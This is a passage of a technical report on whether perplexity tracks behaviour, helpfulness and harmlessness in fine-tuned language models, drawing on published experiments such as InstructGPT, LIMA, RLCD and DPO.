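| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% → 44.8% | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0% → 32.0% | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

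Replacing thirteen tokens per solution with the trained model's choices more than doubled the base model's accuracy on AIME 2025. Even where the two models diverged strongly, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. When the base model's tokens were inserted into the trained model's solutions, most of them looked reasonable to a reader, but they gradually led the solution away from the correct answer.

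This is good evidence that a few choices can determine whether a long answer succeeds. However, the evidence is from mathematics, and because the researchers chose the positions by comparing the two models, it doesn't show that changing any few tokens would have the same effect. Training on demonstrations changed predictions at many more positions.

On safety, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the KL divergence between tuned models and their untuned counterparts was concentrated in the first few tokens of the reply. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found the greatest difference in about the first 10 tokens, over 100 test samples. A simple linear addition to the base model removed nearly all of the difference in those early tokens but less of it in later ones, so the later changes seem more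 complex.

### Measuring the relevant prompts and positions

A developer can detect such changes by computing perplexity on only the affected tokens, but the hard part is knowing which tokens to choose. In the million-token example, perplexity on the 100 opening tokens alone rises from 1.01 to 100.

Models can miss information in long documents despite low perplexity. They can predict most tokens from the last few sentences, so the tokens that depend on much earlier text have little effect on overall perplexity. LongPPL, a measure covered in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), addresses this by using a reference model to select the tokens that are clearly easier to predict with the full text than with a short stretch of it. It drops those that stay hard to predict with the full text and computes perplexity on the rest. The result correlates well with performance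 on long documents.

Ordinary perplexity can still be useful on long texts, though. The survey also reports a significant correlation among versions of a single base model, LLaMA2-7B, with different context-extension methods. LongPPL, meanwhile, can be unstable when few tokens are selected. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than 10 selected tokens because their scores fluctuated and were occasionally extremely large.

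KL divergence can show a change without any reference replies to score. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to be safer, averages the divergence at each position k over the replies in a test set:

average KL at k = (1/|D_k|) × Σ KL(model after training ‖ model before training)

where D_k is the set of samples used for position k. The researchers do this separately for safety prompts and general prompts. The divergence was high throughout the replies to safety prompts and very low on general ones, so a test on general text alone would have missed most of the change.

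High divergence at the start of a reply may reflect the position rather than the token. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two effects on 500 replies to harmful prompts, half plain and half adversarial. For each token that appears at least 15 times, it subtracts the average divergence at the positions where the token occurs from the token's own divergence. The remainder shows whether the token itself matters.

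The most direct check is to send the model the relevant prompts and count how many of its replies are harmful. For the model in the first example, 100 replies would be plenty, because it would decline about 99 times before the change and about once after it. Rare behaviour takes many more replies to detect. If none of 300 replies is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

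Loss on prepared text can reveal changes too small to show up reliably in sampled replies. Suppose the probability of a particular compliant opening rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A sample of 100 replies would still have about a 90 percent chance of not including that opening, but the model's loss on it would fall by 4.6 nats. The model might also comply in other words, so a low probability for one opening doesn't show that the model will refuse.

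Sampling and loss on prepared text both depend on having the right prompts. Developers can't always guess them, because fine-tuning can spread misbehaviour to unrelated requests and compression can also alter a model's behaviour. KL divergence is easy to compute over many kinds of prompt because nobody has to judge the replies, so it can help developers decide where to sample.

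## How can fine-tuning shift perplexity without changing behaviour?

Fine-tuning can change a model's token probabilities substantially without changing which tokens the model picks when it writes. Perplexity can therefore rise or fall while the model's replies stay the same, or at least as good as before.

### Sharper probabilities, same text

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore squares each probability before rescaling. Suppose fine-tuning has the same effect on a model that chooses among three tokens.

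| | Original model | Sharpened model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of token A | 0.7 | 0.907 |
| Probability of token B | 0.2 | 0.074 |
| Probability of token C | 0.1 | 0.019 |
| Perplexity on text from the original distribution | 2.23 | 2.68 |
| Perplexity on text the model samples itself | 2.23 | 1.43 |

If the software always takes the most likely token, it writes A both before and after, so users get identical text. But on text drawn from the original distribution, the loss is

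−(0.7 ln q_A + 0.2 ln q_B + 0.1 ln q_C)

where the q's are the model's probabilities. It rises from 0.802 to 0.987 nats, and perplexity rises by 20 percent.

Many systems sample tokens instead, and then behaviour does change. Token C appears about once in 54 times instead of once in ten, which is an improvement if C begins an insult, but not if it begins an unusual story idea. Over ten independent choices like this, the chance of getting A every time rises from 2.8 to 38 percent, so repeated samples look much more alike. The model hasn't lost any information, because doubling the temperature takes the square root of each probability and restores the original distribution exactly.

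*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B and its tuned version on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. At a temperature of 0.6, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability, the two were almost equally accurate, with the base model getting 78.0 percent right and the tuned model 78.5 percent. At a temperature of 1 with every token allowed, the base model fell to 63.5 percent and the tuned model only to 75.9 percent. Smaller models were less stable. With the same change in sampling, the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B lost a fifth of its accuracy, though its base model lost almost a third.

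### The same text before and after tuning

Tuned models usually have clearly higher perplexity on human text than their base models. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of the base and tuned versions of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models on WikiText-2 and on C4, a collection of web pages. The two versions in each pair share a tokenizer, and all tests used blocks of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the full-precision results, base model first.

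| Parameters | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12.7 → 20.9 | 17.1 → 25.4 | 52.3 → 47.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 9.39 → 16.7 | 13.4 → 19.3 | 61.0 → 60.0 |
| 4 billion | 7.90 → 13.7 | 11.6 → 16.6 | 73.0 → 69.7 |
| 8 billion | 6.99 → 9.71 | 10.4 → 13.3 | 76.7 → 74.7 |
| 14 billion | 6.38 → 8.64 | 9.68 → 12.0 | 80.7 → 78.5 |

Tuning raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by 35 to 78 percent but lowered MMLU scores by only 1 to 5 points. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model predicts Wikipedia text slightly worse than the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, yet it scores almost 14 points higher on MMLU. The close relation between perplexity and ability across base models therefore doesn't hold when base models are compared with tuned ones.

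*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports almost the same values for the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, 9.73 and 13.55. But the Qwen3 perplexities in *ParoQuant* (2025) come from the base models, so a reader who compares them with another paper's results for the tuned models could mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of a compression method.

In base models, perplexity falls steadily as size increases, but this pattern can disappear after fine-tuning. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports perplexities of 29.5, 24.7 and 56.6 for tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, on held-out text from many sources. These results show no such pattern, though the uncertainty is large (26.5 to 114.6 for the largest model).

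### Chat formats, output formats and domains

Developers train assistants on conversations in a fixed layout called a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each turn starts and who is speaking. Templates can also add text. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces examples in which the Qwen2.5 template adds a statement that the model is a helpful assistant, and the Llama 3.1 template adds the current date. Wikipedia articles contain none of this. If fine-tuning changes only the model's predictions on text without a template, its perplexity on Wikipedia will change, but people who use it through a chat program won't see any difference.

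The wrong format can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested how well tuned models screen job applicants with and without the models' chat templates. The template raised the validity score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.622 to 0.781 and that of Gemma-2-2B from 0.287 to 0.576. A tuned model may therefore do poorly on plain text partly because the template is missing.

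But format doesn't explain the whole difference between base and tuned models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over a sum of money. It measured how well the probability each model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject" correlated with the players' decisions. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. It still did better about five times as often as the tuned model, whether both were given identical plain text or the tuned model's chat template.

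The tuned models predicted people's choices better in single-round games, where they won 4.1 times as often, and in choices between lotteries, where they won 2.2 times as often. People's behaviour in these cases is closer to textbook theory. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model's predictions towards how people ought to act, which fits the reversal better than a general loss of predictive ability would. An assistant that is worse at predicting how people retaliate in a bargaining game may still be just as useful to someone who wants advice on bargaining.

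The output format also affects perplexity. Suppose a reply has 10 content tokens with an average loss of 2 nats, which is a perplexity of 7.39. If the developer wraps the reply in 30 tokens of fixed brackets and field names, each with a loss of 0.01 nats, perplexity drops to 1.66, though the content is unchanged. In the tests in *Sample Design Engineering* (2024), JSON, which uses this kind of structure, had by far the lowest perplexity. It gave no better results than a plain list of lines when the prompt contained solved examples, and worse results after fine-tuning.

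Adapting a model to a domain can lower perplexity there without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. For example, a hospital could add a small set of extra parameters, train only these on its clinical notes, and switch them on only for such notes. Perplexity on the notes might fall from 12 to 8, while replies to all other requests would stay the same. If notes made up a tenth of the tokens in a test text, its overall perplexity would fall by 4 percent.

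Training that changes the shared parameters gives no such guarantee. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) measured both perplexity and question-answering accuracy while models trained on new documents. As perplexity on the documents approached 1, the models answered more questions about them correctly, but they also forgot some of what they knew before and did worse on unrelated questions.

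Fine-tuning can also lower perplexity on text unrelated to the new training. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 to make it less sensitive to the order of its input, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rose slightly in the base model, from 12.66 to 12.76, but fell in the chat model, from 17.04 to 15.36. A control run with ordinary formatting also lowered the chat model's perplexity, to 15.85. The paper suggests that the training may have undone some of the chat model's earlier tuning. Lower perplexity could therefore look like an improvement even if the model had become a worse assistant.

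### Predicting human text and writing one's own

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with versions tuned on human preferences. The nine test collections included Wikipedia, news stories and scientific papers published after the models came out, instruction data and conversations with assistants. The tuned models had higher perplexity on all nine, even on conversations like those used in preference training. This makes sense because a model that favours good replies predicts bad ones less well.

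A tuned model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text it had generated itself, while base models stayed well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. On human text, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. Preference training therefore makes a model's predictions highly concentrated on text in its own style and slightly less concentrated on other text, which is different from lowering the temperature everywhere.

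Other models also predict this style easily. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) used GPT-2 to score answers by people and by ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity. This is output perplexity, which doesn't measure how well ChatGPT would have predicted the human answers.

To see where the confidence comes from, Li and colleagues had base and tuned models write 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that both produced a similar variety of short word sequences. The tuned model's most common ten-token sequence still appeared in an average of 60 percent of the replies to a prompt, almost twice as often as the base model's. The tuned model's replies shared the same phrases in the same order, with different text between them.

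The researchers think that these fixed phrases work as an outline and that the trade-off may be unavoidable. To write several hundred coherent tokens, a model has to keep its own future text predictable, while a good predictor of human text has to preserve all the uncertainty in that text. This argument is plausible for a model of limited size, but it isn't a proof. The conditional training that Korbak and colleagues tested shows that one model could in principle do both.

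### Fewer plausible continuations

Yang, Li and Holtzman measure this narrowing with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens while a model writes:

branching factor = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's possible replies to a prompt, and N is their length in tokens. In the three-token example, the value falls from 2.23 to 1.43. The calculation needs no human text, so it measures how varied the model's writing is but not how well the model predicts other people's writing.

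The researchers sampled 50 replies per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The tasks included exam questions, news, stories and the continuation of random strings. Tuning cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its original value overall, and at the start of a reply it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. These values cover only the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability, because the sampling left out the rest.

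In both kinds of model, the branching factor also tended to fall as the reply grew longer. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a reply with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply and then fell again. The decline therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on its own text, whereas tuning lowers the branching factor's starting level.

Which stage of tuning lowers the branching factor most depends on the model. In story writing, training on demonstrations lowered it by 42.3 percent for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and preference training lowered it by 20.5 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter version, demonstrations lowered it by 14.9 percent and preference training by 25.6 percent. In a different set of models, demonstrations lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either of two preference-training methods then lowered it to 2.17.

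Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model towards predictable text that the base model could already write. They had the base Llama-3-70B model write replies, with a small tuned model supplying a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor then fell quickly. A few assistant-style words were enough to make the base model's writing much more predictable, which fits the finding that base and tuned models choose the same token at most positions. The experiment doesn't show that the replies were as helpful or safe as the tuned model's.

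Narrowing can be harmful even when the most likely answer stays the same, because the model may become more confident in a wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed a version of Llama 3.1 through training on demonstrations, preferences and rewards, and found that its probabilities became sharper after every stage. Across the models it tested, the later stages multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7. Anyone who uses a model's probabilities to decide when to trust it would notice that change.

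### Mixing prediction back into preference training

OpenAI's researchers tried to limit such side effects when they built InstructGPT in 2022. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse on some public benchmarks, so they added ordinary training on text to each update. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the objective was

average reward of replies + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

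*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the coefficient γ sets the strength of the text training. Setting γ = 0 gives plain reinforcement learning. The second term is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so it directly rewards low perplexity.

The two terms can conflict. In the earlier corpus, 30 percent of replies are abusive. If abuse gets a reward of −1 and civility a reward of 0, the best model with γ = 1 is abusive 16 percent of the time. Its perplexity on the choice between abuse and civility is 1.95, compared with 1.84 for the best predictor. With γ = 0.1, the best model is abusive 2.8 percent of the time and has a perplexity of 2.98. But this assumes that the model can't distinguish a user's request from a web page. If it can, it may predict abuse on web pages and still answer users politely, in which case the extra training doesn't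 make its behaviour towards users worse.

Ouyang and colleagues report that people preferred both versions of InstructGPT, with and without the text training, to GPT-3. Mixing in the text training only partly fixed the benchmark regressions. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the remaining regressions among the method's main limitations.

### When a rise means lost ability

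If a rise in perplexity comes only from sharpening, raising the temperature will remove it. A developer can find the temperature that minimises perplexity on one sample of human text, then use it to recompute perplexity on another. Sharpening does not explain any rise that remains.

Sharpening also leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, so it cannot affect a test that uses only their ranks. Li and colleagues ran such a test on LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, by counting how many wrong tokens were ranked above the correct one. The average was 7.6 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 10.0 for its chat version, and the share of exactly correct predictions fell from 68.4 to 56.7 percent. With 70 billion parameters, the average rose from 6.2 to 8.6, but exact predictions fell only from 67.6 to 66.5 percent. Tuning had clearly changed more than the temperature,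 and it had made the smaller model noticeably worse at this task.

Retraining is another way to check whether a model has lost a skill, since a skill that comes back quickly was probably still there. Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on text from the test collections, and the tuned models still predicted it worse. The researchers point out that this doesn't settle whether the ability was gone or just hard to recover.

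The clearest sign is that other scores fall at the same time. Zheng and colleagues also tested quantised models, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Three versions of Qwen3-4B show the contrast.

| Version | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average of six common-sense tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 16 bits | 7.90 | 68.7 | 73.0 |
| Tuned, 16 bits | 13.7 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Base, 3 bits | 15.0 | 55.2 | 51.6 |

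The tuned model and the 3-bit model have similar perplexities, but only the 3-bit model has lost much of its ability. Compression adds errors to the parameters without training the model towards any goal, so there is little reason to expect it to cause only a harmless change of style.

Very large rises in perplexity are easier to interpret. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examined quantised models downloadable from public libraries. The five non-functional ones it measured had 27 to 5,700 times the perplexity of the originals, while working 4-bit versions stayed within about 5 percent. Between these extremes, perplexity is a much less reliable guide to whether a model works. One version with about 6 times the original perplexity still solved 76 of 164 test tasks.

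## Does perplexity track helpfulness in tuned models?

A tuned model with lower perplexity does not reliably give more helpful responses. In two influential experiments, responses kept improving while the model got worse at predicting held-out answers. Perplexity is more informative about helpfulness when developers use it to compare two answers to the same request, or measure it on fine-tuning examples before training on them.

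### Training past the lowest loss

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out text starts to rise, since this usually means that the model is memorising its training examples. When OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for InstructGPT, using about 13,000 prompts, the model was already overfitting after one epoch, a full pass through the data. They trained for 16 epochs anyway, because further training improved both human ratings and the scores from a reward model, which predicts the responses people will prefer. They chose the final versions by reward-model score because they had found that it predicted human preferences better than held-out loss did.

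The reward model was also imperfect. It predicted 69.6 percent of the choices made by labellers outside its training group, although labellers agreed with each other only about 73 to 77 percent of the time. The researchers still used held-out loss when training the models that served as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They trained these models for only two epochs on demonstrations, with some ordinary text mixed in, and picked learning rates that gave low losses on held-out samples of both.

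Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw a similar pattern in *LIMA*, a version of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that they tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. They measured its perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of the responses LIMA generated from 1 to 6. Perplexity and the ratings both rose during training. The trends were similar for versions with 7 and 30 billion parameters and for other mixtures of training data.

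The researchers therefore ignored perplexity and picked a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 prompts. On 300 other prompts, people judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback, in 65 percent.

The LIMA result doesn't show that, of two finished models, the one with higher perplexity is generally better, because perplexity and quality both changed with the amount of training. Only 400 of the 1,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange, and a model that learns the style of the other 600 may get worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers. ChatGPT was also told to give the top rating only to responses with a clear structure, such as headings or lists, so some of the improvement may have been in formatting.

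One likely reason that worse predictions can come with better responses is that further training concentrates the model's probability on a single good way of answering. Suppose half of the held-out answers to a request are helpful and in the style of the demonstrations, 40 percent are helpful but in another style, and 10 percent are unhelpful.

| | Model with the lowest loss | After more training |
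|---|---|---|
| Helpful, demonstration style | 50% | 90% |
| Helpful, another style | 40% | 8% |
| Unhelpful | 10% | 2% |
| Perplexity on the kind of answer | 2.57 | 4.28 |

After more training, the model is unhelpful only a fifth as often, but its perplexity is two thirds higher. Most of the extra loss comes from helpful answers that the model would now word differently, and this loss doesn't matter to a user who wants one good answer.

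Small datasets may add to the effect. With 1,000 examples in batches of 32, LIMA's parameters changed only about 31 times per epoch. The model could therefore still have been learning how an assistant behaves after it had begun to memorise particular wordings. This behaviour takes few examples to learn but matters a good deal to users. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations to the training data, the share of excellent responses in test conversations rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent.

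These experiments don't show how much each explanation contributes. But LIMA's responses in the human comparison were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which already removes many unlikely continuations. If the researchers used the same setting to compare stages of training, sharper probabilities are probably not the whole explanation.

### Output perplexity and helpfulness

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) measured both output perplexity and helpfulness in *RLCD*, a paper named after their training method. The method has a base model write two replies to the same request, one with a short note asking for a helpful response and one with a note asking for an unhelpful one. The researchers automatically label the reply prompted for helpfulness as better, train a preference model on many such pairs, and use it for reinforcement learning.

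The researchers compared RLCD with two alternatives. In RLAIF, a language model judges two replies written without such notes. In context distillation, a model is fine-tuned on only the replies written with the "helpful" note. The researchers tuned LLaMA-7B with each method, using training data from either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. They used GPT-3 to measure the perplexity of each tuned model's replies, and a separate reward model trained on human preferences to score their quality. The table shows the results on requests for information or advice.

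| Method and source of training data | Output perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 2.17 | −1.01 |
| Context distillation, 7B | 2.16 | −0.19 |
| RLAIF, 7B | 2.23 | 0.06 |
| RLCD, 7B | 2.24 | 0.98 |
| Context distillation, 30B | 2.00 | −0.28 |
| RLAIF, 30B | 2.28 | 0.91 |
| RLCD, 30B | 2.15 | 0.80 |

RLCD raised output perplexity by 3 percent with data from the smaller model and lowered it by 1 percent with data from the larger one. People rated both versions much more helpful than the untuned model, with average scores of 6.52 and 6.42 on 200 examples, compared with 2.48 and 2.58 for the untuned model. The two scores in each comparison add up to 9. Context distillation with data from the larger model had the lowest perplexity in the table, but people clearly preferred RLCD's replies.

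Across the seven rows, the correlation between output perplexity and reward is +0.49, so models with higher reward tended to write less predictable text. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, though, and length may have affected both measures. Replies from the 7B version of RLCD averaged 118 tokens, compared with about 35 for each alternative with the same data source. Longer replies can contain more useful information and give the scoring model more context for later tokens.

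RLCD's story outlines had the highest perplexity with either data source, but people still preferred them to the outlines from context distillation, which had the lowest. Yang and colleagues suggest that RLCD had learned to write more interesting outlines, which would naturally be more surprising.

### Comparing two answers

Perplexity measured only on good answers doesn't show how likely the model is to give bad ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method of preference training, compares the model's probabilities for good and bad answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents it as a way to train on human preferences without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model, and reports results similar to or better than those of existing methods.

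The derivation starts from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to maximise reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the model before preference training. A coefficient β sets the cost of moving away. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the best possible model gives an answer y to a request x the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

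Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when we compare two answers. What remains is the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. DPO treats this ratio as the model's implied reward and trains the model so that preferred answers have a higher implied reward than rejected ones. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises

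−ln σ(β × [ln(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − ln(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in reward into the probability that w beats l.

Dividing by the reference probability matters because an answer can be unlikely for reasons unrelated to its quality. A correct answer full of rare chemical names has high perplexity under both models, but the ratio shows only what tuning changed. An example with two 100-token answers and β = 0.1 shows what average perplexity misses.

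| Model | Loss on preferred answer | Loss on rejected answer | Perplexity on preferred | Perplexity on both | Implied chance that preferred wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100 nats | 100 nats | 2.72 | 2.72 | 50% |
| A | 95 | 115 | 2.59 | 2.86 | 88% |
| B | 115 | 95 | 3.16 | 2.86 | 12% |
| C | 110 | 130 | 3.00 | 3.32 | 88% |

Models A and B have the same perplexity on the two answers together but opposite preferences. Perplexity on the preferred answer alone distinguishes A from B, but it makes C look worse than the reference model, even though C has learned the preference as well as A and has the same DPO loss. So DPO can make good answers less likely, as long as it lowers the probability of bad answers more.

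Model C also shows a weakness of DPO. If both answers have become less likely, some other text has become more likely, and this pair doesn't show whether that text is any good.

### When good answers become too likely

Some developers add a term to the training objective that keeps the probability of preferred answers high. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether a higher probability helps. They further trained two tuned models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods, with six settings for each. One of their two datasets had 62,600 pairs of answers.

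During training, the researchers measured the average log-probability per token of preferred answers in the held-out pairs, which is log-perplexity with the sign reversed. They also had the models answer 433 varied prompts and used a reward model to estimate how often each model's answers would beat those of competitors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The best results usually came when the probability of preferred answers was in the middle of the observed range. A curve that could rise and then fall fitted the results better than a straight line, reducing the error by about 24 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26 percent for the larger one. The curve's extra parameter makes some improvement inevitable, but the best scores in the heatmaps of individual results were also away from the extremes. Widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers didn't reliably help. With DPO and the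 related method IPO, very large gaps coincided with falling scores after about 1,000 training steps.

Length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since its correlation with the probability of preferred answers was weak and not statistically significant for either model. Shi and colleagues instead point to diversity. Models that gave preferred answers a somewhat lower probability wrote more varied text and coped better with new prompts. Lower perplexity on preferred answers went with better scores on two tests of factual recall, but it didn't reliably improve open-ended responses.

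Too much diversity also made responses worse. The researchers found two warning signs in the model's ten most likely tokens at each position: either their probabilities became less even after first becoming more even, or their combined probability fell, so the model chose odd tokens more often. Developers can measure both without human ratings and could use them to decide when to stop.

The study used a reward model rather than people, and both models came from one company. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that too much optimisation also harmed other models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, across three training methods.

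### Finding mislabelled preferences

Perplexity can help to detect preferences once the scoring model has learned something about them. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, used it to find pairs in which someone had labelled the worse answer as preferred. For each pair, they computed

difference = log-perplexity with chosen answer − log-perplexity with rejected answer

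where the scored text includes the request. A large positive value means that the model finds the supposedly better answer less likely, which suggests a wrong label.

To test this, Kong and colleagues randomly swapped some of the labels in a dataset. Before preference training, the differences for correct and swapped pairs were both centred on zero, so they did not distinguish the two kinds of pair. The researchers then trained the scoring model with DPO on a small set of correctly labelled pairs (about 50 were enough), after which the differences formed two overlapping groups. They took the clearest cases from each group, corrected the labels that looked wrong, added these cases to the training data, and repeated the process until the groups were well separated. Finally, they swapped the labels of all pairs above a threshold and trained a new model on the corrected dataset.

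The table shows reward accuracy, a win rate on test data, for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Robust DPO is an existing method that adjusts the training loss to allow for wrong labels.

| Labels swapped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | DPO after perplexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 82.6% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 53.2% | 90.5% | 94.9% |

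Correct examples were essential. With 40 percent of labels swapped, accuracy was 95.4 percent with 50 correct pairs but only 81.4 percent with 10. On a harder dataset of conversations, a smaller model reached 68.5 percent after correction, compared with 52.4 percent with ordinary DPO.

Random swaps are probably easier to find than real mistakes, which people are more likely to make when two answers are nearly equal in quality. Still, the experiment shows that the model's perplexities contained almost no information about preferences until preference training added it. Even then, the useful measure was the difference in perplexity between the two answers in a pair, which averaging over all the answers would have hidden.

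### Choosing data for fine-tuning

The best evidence linking perplexity to successful tuning concerns training-data perplexity. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a wide range of base models on coding, mathematics and general-task datasets, producing more than 1,000 models to compare under controlled conditions. The base model's perplexity on the training data consistently predicted how well fine-tuning worked, with larger gains at lower perplexity. It was often a better predictor than superficial similarity between the training data and the benchmark.

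This evidence covers many models and datasets, so it is much broader than the trend within LIMA's training. It gives developers a practical way to choose between datasets before paying for any training. They have to repeat the measurement for each base model, though, because Harada and colleagues found that some combinations of training data and task helped every model while others helped only some.

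Low-perplexity data may work well because the model can learn the task without changing many of its other predictions. But lower perplexity can't always be better. If a model already gives every token in an example a probability close to 1, the loss is almost zero and training on the example barely changes the model. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, and it is unlikely to make an assistant more helpful.

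The result is compatible with the experiments on InstructGPT and LIMA because it concerns which dataset to train on rather than when to stop training. A developer could choose the dataset with the lowest perplexity under the base model, then train on it past the point of lowest held-out loss. Zeng and colleagues found that, among 50 variants of one model, those with lower perplexity did worse after fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict the result either, because they used perplexity to compare models rather than datasets. Harada and colleagues measured success on benchmarks, which capture only part of what people mean by a helpful response.

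### Coverage of good answers

Tuning often works by finding good answers a model can already write and making them more likely. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper, explains why cross-entropy can be a poor guide to whether this will succeed. It proposes instead measuring coverage, which is how much probability the model places on high-quality answers. It proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for further training, and for methods such as best-of-n selection, to succeed.

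Three hypothetical models answer a large set of requests, each with exactly one good answer. Model A gives the good answer a probability of 0.9 on half the requests and about 0.0009 on the rest. Model B gives it 0.02 on every request. Model C gives it 0.5 on nine tenths of the requests and e^(−50), which is practically zero, on the others. For each request, a program that always recognises the good answer then selects from 100 samples from each model.

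| Model | Average loss per good answer | Good with one sample | Good with the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.55 nats | 45% | 54% |
| B | 3.91 nats | 2% | 87% |
| C | 5.62 nats | 45% | 90% |

The ranking by cross-entropy is the reverse of the ranking after selection. Model C's average loss is high because of a few requests on which it is very unlikely to produce a good answer, even in 100 samples. Once a good answer is that rare, making it rarer still adds to the loss but barely changes the result after selection. Model A has the lowest loss, but on half the requests its good answers are too rare for 100 samples to help much.

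The same problem limits reinforcement learning, which can reward a good answer only if the model writes it. If a good answer has a probability of one in a million, 64 attempts will almost certainly miss it. The formula behind DPO shows that the starting probability matters even with perfect training. Suppose that good answers have a reward 5β higher than all others, which multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model gives good answers a total probability of 1 percent, the best tuned model raises it to 60 percent, but a starting probability of one in a million rises to only 0.015 percent.

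*The Coverage Principle* also explains why predicting text is still useful preparation for tuning. It proves that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage generalises to new examples faster than cross-entropy does. Cross-entropy can depend on features of the problem such as text length, because each further token adds loss, but coverage avoids this dependence. The paper uses these results to propose new ways to choose between saved versions of a model, adjust training updates and generate text.

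Coverage is harder to measure than perplexity because someone has to decide which answers are good. A program can often check answers in mathematics or code, but advice and stories need human judgement or a reward model. It is also hard to tell by sampling whether good answers have a probability of 2 percent or one in a million, although the prospects for further training are very different.

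## Does perplexity track harmlessness in tuned models?

Perplexity is a weak guide to how often a tuned model gives harmful replies. Compression, watermarking and further fine-tuning can change a model's safety in ways that ordinary perplexity tests may miss. Choosing the most predictable of several replies also doesn't reliably yield a safer one. Perplexity has shown more promise for comparing safety examples, although the evidence for this is weaker than the published correlations suggest.

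### Compression

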